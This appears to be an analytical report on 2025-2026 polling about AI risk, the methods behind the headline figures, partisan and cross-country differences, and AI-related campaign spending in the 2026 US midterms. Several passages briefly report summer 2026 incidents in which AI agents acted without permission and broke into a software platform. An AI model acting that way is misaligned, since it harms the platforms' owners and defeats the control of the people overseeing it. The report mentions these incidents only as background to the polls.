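Quinnipiac's 73% of September 2026 is not directly comparable with the 36% of late 2024, because Quinnipiac asked about AI that could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is a milder idea than AI ending the human race. Concern may well have grown a lot, but measuring by how much would require asking the same question again after the incidents of summer 2026.

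Questions about AI in general suggest that Americans became more negative during 2025:

- Quinnipiac found that the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. TechSpot gives the size of the March sample.
- In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), the share calling AI programs bad for America rose from 28% in July 2025 to 40% in December. It had been 34% in June 2023.

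These general attitudes changed little after the incidents of summer 2026. Quinnipiac's figure was 53% in September, almost the same as in March. This may be because the question concerns daily life, which changed for few people after agents broke into a software platform. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, but with samples of this size, a 3-point difference could easily be chance.

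The Pew Research Center has also polled Americans on AI repeatedly. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that a majority were concerned in Pew's 2026 poll, and that their main fear was still job losses.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The three answers counted in that figure add up to 63%, and about two in five of the people who gave them chose "moderate", the mildest of the three. Polling began on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development.

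Three months earlier, 27% of registered voters had said that AI was likely to cause extinction. Hardly any of them ranked AI among their top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The 27% isn't directly comparable with Politico's figures, but it suggests that far fewer people expect extinction than see a real risk of it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% thought staying ahead was more important. "Serious harm to society" could mean mass deaths, but also unemployment or false news stories.

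In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many respondents had therefore just heard the industry's own warnings, which is a reason to check whether their concern lasts, though not a reason to doubt its sincerity.

Most people wanted AI companies to slow down, and fewer wanted them to stop:

| Poll | Support for slowing | Support for stopping or pausing |
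|---|---|---|
| Politico | Not offered | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 55% said slowing would be good, 13% bad | Not asked |
| Quinnipiac | 47% | 30% for stopping until someone can evaluate safety |

Support for a halt was lower in Quinnipiac's poll, probably because respondents could choose a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A permanent ban on superintelligence, like the one Sanders proposed, is a different policy from any of these.

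AP-NORC's October poll asked people about a list of possible government priorities. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Because the poll named both priorities, these results don't show how many people would have raised either one unprompted.

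We can learn much less about public concern over mass-casualty harm from the Chapman survey than its coverage suggested. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, wrote that people were more afraid of AI than of a loved one getting a terminal diagnosis. The two AI fears near the top of Chapman's list were about harm to the political process (third) and the economy (seventh), not about AI killing people. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top 10 "doesn't tell the full story".

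### Misuse, agents and biological weapons

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves. The 19-point gap is much larger than chance would explain, and it is a little surprising because the news that month was mostly about agents acting without permission.

The order was similar in GovAI's 2018 survey. 56% of respondents thought it more than 60% likely that AI-assisted cyberattacks would affect many Americans within ten years, and 46% thought the same of AI systems making decisions that went against people's values, such as physically harming someone.

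People who choose one answer may still worry about the other. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. People's answers about extinction may also partly reflect fear of misuse. In a Yahoo poll from October 2025, most respondents expected AI to destroy humanity one day, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central (2025). Those answers are consistent if respondents imagined people using AI to destroy humanity.

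Quinnipiac asked about "harm to humanity", which is broad enough to include fraud, surveillance and fake videos, so its 52% isn't a measure of concern about weapons. No question in the table is about biological weapons alone, though biology has dominated the policy debate since 2023.

Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) comes closest to measuring how many people expected AI-assisted weapons. The progressive advocacy group asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways and gave biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons as examples. Anyone who expected people to develop such weapons with AI had reason to answer yes, but the question also mentioned blackmail, so someone who worried only about that would have answered yes too. The 63% who answered yes is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the share who expected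 AI-assisted weapons than to an estimate of it.

Demand Progress also asked about liability. Among respondents, 59% wanted people harmed by faulty AI recommendations to be able to hold companies liable, and 20% wanted Congress to protect the companies. The group illustrated the second option with an AI service that helped someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. Few people would choose an option described like that, so the answers are weak evidence of how likely respondents thought such help was.

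Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a Gallup poll thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. But an "attack" might be a computer intrusion that kills nobody. Foreign governments also already have scientists, so the result is weak evidence of how concerned people are about AI helping novices.

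The clearest evidence on biology comes from 2025, when Seismic asked 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland where AI would do good or harm. They expected it to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. Many were presumably thinking of vaccines and early detection, which AI might improve, so the answer doesn't show that they had considered AI-assisted weapons and dismissed them. But it does suggest that the warnings common in Congress had not led most people to see biology as an AI danger.

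### Differences between the parties

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every comparison below, but the gap was smaller on questions about danger than on those about policy. Respondents are grouped by their 2024 vote in the Politico rows and by party in the others.

| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
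| Concerned that some technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

YouGov asked about technology in general in its survey, so the second row isn't specifically about AI.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the gap between the two groups came from the next answer, "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. The Trump voters' answers were quite far from the view Trump expressed on 14 September, in the middle of the polling, when he called the extinction risk a hoax.

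Republicans may be less willing to act on the danger because action usually means regulation, which they tend to distrust, or because they think slowing down would help China. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with other countries highly important. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States shouldn't fall behind in AI even if keeping up meant taking risks, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax.

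AI is still less partisan than most issues in American politics. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. In October, AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

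AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, so unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to be the main cause of public concern.

### Six countries compared

Politico asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as in the United States, with 12,407 respondents in total. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Germans and Spaniards were the least worried, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*.

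The French total was 62.3%, almost the same as the American one, but 12.2% of French respondents thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% of Americans. The average for all six countries was 12%, so the five countries other than the United States averaged about 11%.

Support for a pause varied even less. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. With about 2,000 respondents in each country, a difference of less than 3 points could easily be due to chance, so the British, French and American results are hard to tell apart. In every country, more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue.

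People disagreed more about whether their country should put safety ahead of keeping up in AI. About 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept their country falling behind if its AI were safer and more responsible. The French were almost evenly split, with 42.6% willing to fall behind and 40.2% unwilling. Among the French, 50.3% of men but only 31% of women wanted to keep up even if it meant taking risks.

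These countries are all rich and Western, and they may agree partly because the same warnings were in the news everywhere at the time. In an earlier YouGov survey of several countries, only 9% to 16% of people in Western countries put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* cautions against applying findings from North America and Europe to the rest of the world.

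Global surveys support that caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that 59% of people worldwide thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks in 2025, up from 55% the year before, although 52% said the products made them nervous. People in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were among the most optimistic. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), from the Social Science Research Council, summarises a yearly survey of 32 countries that found attitudes had changed little since a sudden shift when ChatGPT appeared. The sharper concern among Americans in 2025 and 2026 may therefore not be a worldwide trend.

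### The public and the experts

Seventeen percent of Americans said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, which is a more pessimistic view than even that of the insiders who warn of the risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei's estimate of 1 in 4 covers every way in which AI's future might go very badly, not only extinction.

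The gap is harder to judge for the other answers. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and someone who thinks it is 40% might both reasonably call it a moderate risk. Politico also set no time limit, whereas Hubinger was talking about ten years. Many experts who disagree strongly could therefore have given the same answer in Politico's poll.

Specialists may be more worried than the public about AI's biological risks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's poll, about 70% of specialists thought AI was making a bioweapon more likely or soon would. That is close to the 63% Demand Progress found, but the specialists were answering a much narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of epidemic risk can't be compared with public opinion, because none of the polls in the table asked about such an epidemic.

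Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less afraid. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as other people that some technology would end the human race (43% and 41%). People who say they know a lot about AI aren't necessarily experts, and some may just have read more of the warnings.

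The public is also less cynical about those warnings than some critics are. About half of Americans told Politico that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. French respondents split almost identically over warnings from the companies' employees. Yet 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people apparently think these leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it.

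## How firm the concern is and how much it weighs in politics

The finding that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity doesn't show how firmly they believe it, or whether any of them would change their vote over it. People can tell a pollster that something worries them even if they seldom think about it.

### How pollsters arrive at a headline number

Politico's 63% includes everyone who called the risk "moderate". Without them, the figures in The Blaze add up to 37%. Politico could have used the same answers to report that 63% of Americans did *not* call the risk significant, by counting those who chose "moderate" with those who saw less risk or didn't know.

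Demand Progress got its own 63% by asking about biological weapons and blackmail in one question, so the published result doesn't show how many people expected each. If 60% expected AI-assisted weapons, 10% expected blackmail and 7% expected both, 63% would answer yes. The total would be the same if 10% expected weapons, 60% expected blackmail and 7% expected both.

Small changes between polls cause a different problem. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise might seem just large enough to be real. But that margin applies to a single poll, and a change between two polls contains the sampling error of both. If the August poll also had about 1,277 respondents, the margin on the difference is

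$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1277} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for the margin of error on the change to be as small as 3 points. The Straits Times adds that 39% was the highest figure since the question began in March, but this is also weak evidence. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had never moved, the latest of the seven polls would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

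CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reports that 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, compared with 68% in 2023. The 2026 poll had 4,531 respondents. If the earlier one was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so the rise is probably real. But it is quite small for three years in which AI changed so much. Most Americans who worry about AI in general seem to have been already worried in 2023.

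### Agreement, web panels and sponsors

People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, whatever the content. Suppose that 20% of respondents agree with anything, and that the other 80% favour a proposal by three to one. Then 80% will agree with a statement supporting the proposal, and 40% will agree with its opposite. A pollster can detect this by giving each version to a random half of the sample and checking whether the two results add up to more than 100%.

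The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, used several question formats in one poll of 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. When the institute gave arguments for and against a policy, support was lower, at 59% for government safety tests and 55% for shared international standards. Agreement bias probably explains some of this gap, but the policies also differ, and few people object to an off switch when the question mentions no drawbacks.

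The alternatives offered mattered even more. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% of respondents wanted to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. When the other choice was "regulatory guardrails", 21% supported the same ban. The 21% is a better guide to what voters want, because even the industry's main lobbying network supports some federal rules. An advocate could still truthfully say that 63% of voters chose a ban.

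AIPI recruited its respondents through web panels, where people often answer for a small reward and some click without reading. If 10% of a sample clicked at random among five answers, an answer chosen by 3% of attentive people would show up as 4.7%, and one chosen by 60% would show up as 56%. Careless clicking therefore inflates rare answers most, and Politico's 17% for "almost certain" is more vulnerable to it than the 63%. AIPI was more careful about this than some news polls. It adjusted for attention checks and published a margin of error of 4.2 points, which is wider than the textbook 3.1 for a sample of that size and so probably allows for weighting.

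The general unease doesn't come only from web panels. Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone for its similarly gloomy March 2026 poll, as Bloomberg reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules and so has an interest in finding support for them, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,000 registered voters. The table compares both groups' results with the closest questions from other pollsters.

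| Subject | Advocacy group | Other pollster |
|---|---|---|
| General view of AI | AIPI: 56% more concerned, 18% more excited | Quinnipiac University: 53% more harm than good, 34% more good |
| Safety rules for companies | AIPI: 65% for compulsory government review, 22% for voluntary | Quinnipiac: 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against |
| Safety or speed | AIPI: 69% for a focus on safety review, 19% for a focus on opportunity | Reuters/Ipsos: 73% for safe development, 23% for staying ahead |
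| Foreign use of AI against the US | Americans for Responsible Innovation: 76% likely | Gallup: nearly 90% likely |

The advocates' results are not consistently more alarming, and the university found much more support for safety rules than AIPI did. The questions aren't identical, but this is decent evidence that wording matters more than who pays for the poll. Sponsors have more influence over which questions they ask and which results they promote. For example, AIPI's "guardrails" option mentioned preventing bioweapons, and each side in the fight over California's SB 1047 described the bill in its own terms.

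Timing may also have affected Politico's results, because it polled in the three days after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI. General pessimism about AI persisted into November, when two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Politico would have to repeat its question in a quieter month to find out whether the fear of extinction also lasted.

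### Where AI ranks among people's worries

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it. The best way to measure it is to ask an open-ended question, such as what people consider the country's most important problem. A survey about AI can't measure salience well because its questions prompt respondents to think about AI.

Election surveys come closer, although they usually ask voters to choose from a list of issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 midterm voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration, health care and possibly AI. The economy also ranked first in a Pew survey, according to Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and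 Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

None of these polls asked people to choose between mass deaths, fraud, lost jobs, false information and higher energy bills as dangers of AI. Separate questions give only a rough idea of how people would rank these dangers. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In June, 53% told Reuters/Ipsos they feared AI could put someone in their household out of work.

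When people are asked directly, their fear for human survival is not obviously weaker than their concern about AI's effect on the environment. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found that 41% of Americans were at least very concerned about the environmental effect, while 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about a threat to human survival. The environmental concern may carry more political weight because people can do something about a data centre, such as going to a council meeting or voting in a local referendum, but have no such local vote on engineered viruses.

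Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that national security ranked first among the AI issues voters wanted the administration to address. Pew, by contrast, found that people's main fear about AI is losing jobs. These findings may not conflict, because what people want a president to work on can differ from what they fear most for themselves, and "national security" includes spying and hacking as well as weapons.

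Voters also worry about biological attack as a danger in its own right. Lucas (2026), in *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*, reports that 29% of 800 registered voters polled in March 2026 were extremely concerned about it. That placed it below terrorism (37%), nuclear proliferation (35%) and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (34%), but above Russia, China and border security. The levels may be higher than usual because the sponsor, Defend Forgotten America, wants more protection for rural areas and the United States was in a conflict with Iran at the time, but the ranking should be more reliable.

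In the same poll, 86% favoured more federal spending on preparedness for biological threats, but only 52% called it a high or top priority. Some of the 34-point gap probably comes from people who support more spending but wouldn't mind much if it didn't happen.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026.

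| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

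*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks also spent elsewhere, such as on Florida's race for governor, which may explain part of the difference. By either count, they spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election.

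Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence that its money changed results, because it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each had a 25% chance would expect about 41 winners even if its money changed nothing. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

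Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives another explanation, that Leading the Future considered its money more effective in primaries, where fewer voters know the candidates. Both may be true. A group that wants access to lawmakers can also benefit from supporting candidates who are going to win anyway.

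The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation.

It could still have frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, thinks the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding the subject. If so, the plan partly backfired. NDTV Profit reports that the defeat mobilised AI-safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees.

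In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. AI may have contributed, but Republicans did badly across the country that night. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. Party probably mattered more than AI regulation, since the Republicans who supported regulation should have done better if voters had mainly been punishing candidates for opposing it.

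### What voters said afterwards

In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, and Reason ran the headline *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This is compatible with the surveys in which the economy came far ahead, because a voter can have many major factors but only one top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community, but this doesn't show how much the issue affected their choice of candidate. CBS News' separate account of how Democrats won (2026) discussed prices, tariffs, immigration and Iran, but not AI.

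NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centres. Climate Power, which paid for the poll, has an interest in the result. Even if the figure is right, many of those voters may have preferred the Democrats on this issue because they were already voting for them.

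On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes are harder to dismiss because the outcome affected jobs and tax revenue where the voters lived. But the measures were about buildings, power and water, and the results don't show that anyone was voting against AI-assisted weapons. TPM's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the fear of extinction and the anger over data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition", which seems right.

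### What legislators cite

Members of Congress who talk about AI usually raise more than one danger. Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator who had asked about the missing DNA-screening rules, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech but used it to attack technology billionaires. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Chris Van Hollen demands mandatory safeguards against "grave harm", while Bernie Sanders complains that a handful of very rich people make all the decisions.

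Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and won a House seat. Having one member who knows how to draft such a law may improve its chances of passing more than a small rise in public support would.

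The AI industry's campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida got over $2 million in advertising from the network, endorsed state AI regulation. Both presumably thought their voters wanted AI regulated. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear opposing voters more than they fear the industry's spending.

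### Wide but shallow

The main argument that the concern is shallow is that, when pollsters ask, most people agree AI could be catastrophic, but few put it first when they vote. Support for a ban also falls from 63% to 21% when respondents can choose a milder option. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that is common but doesn't affect votes. Suppose 70% of voters want stricter AI rules and 1 in 100 of them would switch parties over it, while 15% want looser rules and 1 in 10 of them would switch. A candidate who supports stricter rules would gain 0.7% of voters and lose 1.5%.

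There are also good arguments that public concern about AI carries political weight. The people who most strongly want looser rules seem to be donors more than voters, and they lost several of the contests they spent the most on. The ballot measures suggest that some concerns about AI do change votes, and those concerns can grow quickly. The share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from about half to about two-thirds in a year, according to an AP poll. In AIPI's poll, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. People are not especially good at predicting this, but candidates see the same polls and may respond to them.

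An issue can affect policy even if it is no one's top priority. Few voters have chosen a senator because of the rules for testing medicines, but voters would blame a senator who weakened those rules just before a drug disaster. Legislators may likewise act on AI-assisted weapons to avoid blame for something voters aren't yet thinking about.

By November 2026, American concern about AI as a whole was no longer shallow, because data centres had become an issue people voted on. Concern about mass-casualty harm still seems shallow. Voters would probably accept strong rules against such harm, but there is little sign that they would punish a member of Congress for failing to pass them. That favours opponents of regulation, because under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators who would rather avoid the subject can block a bill.
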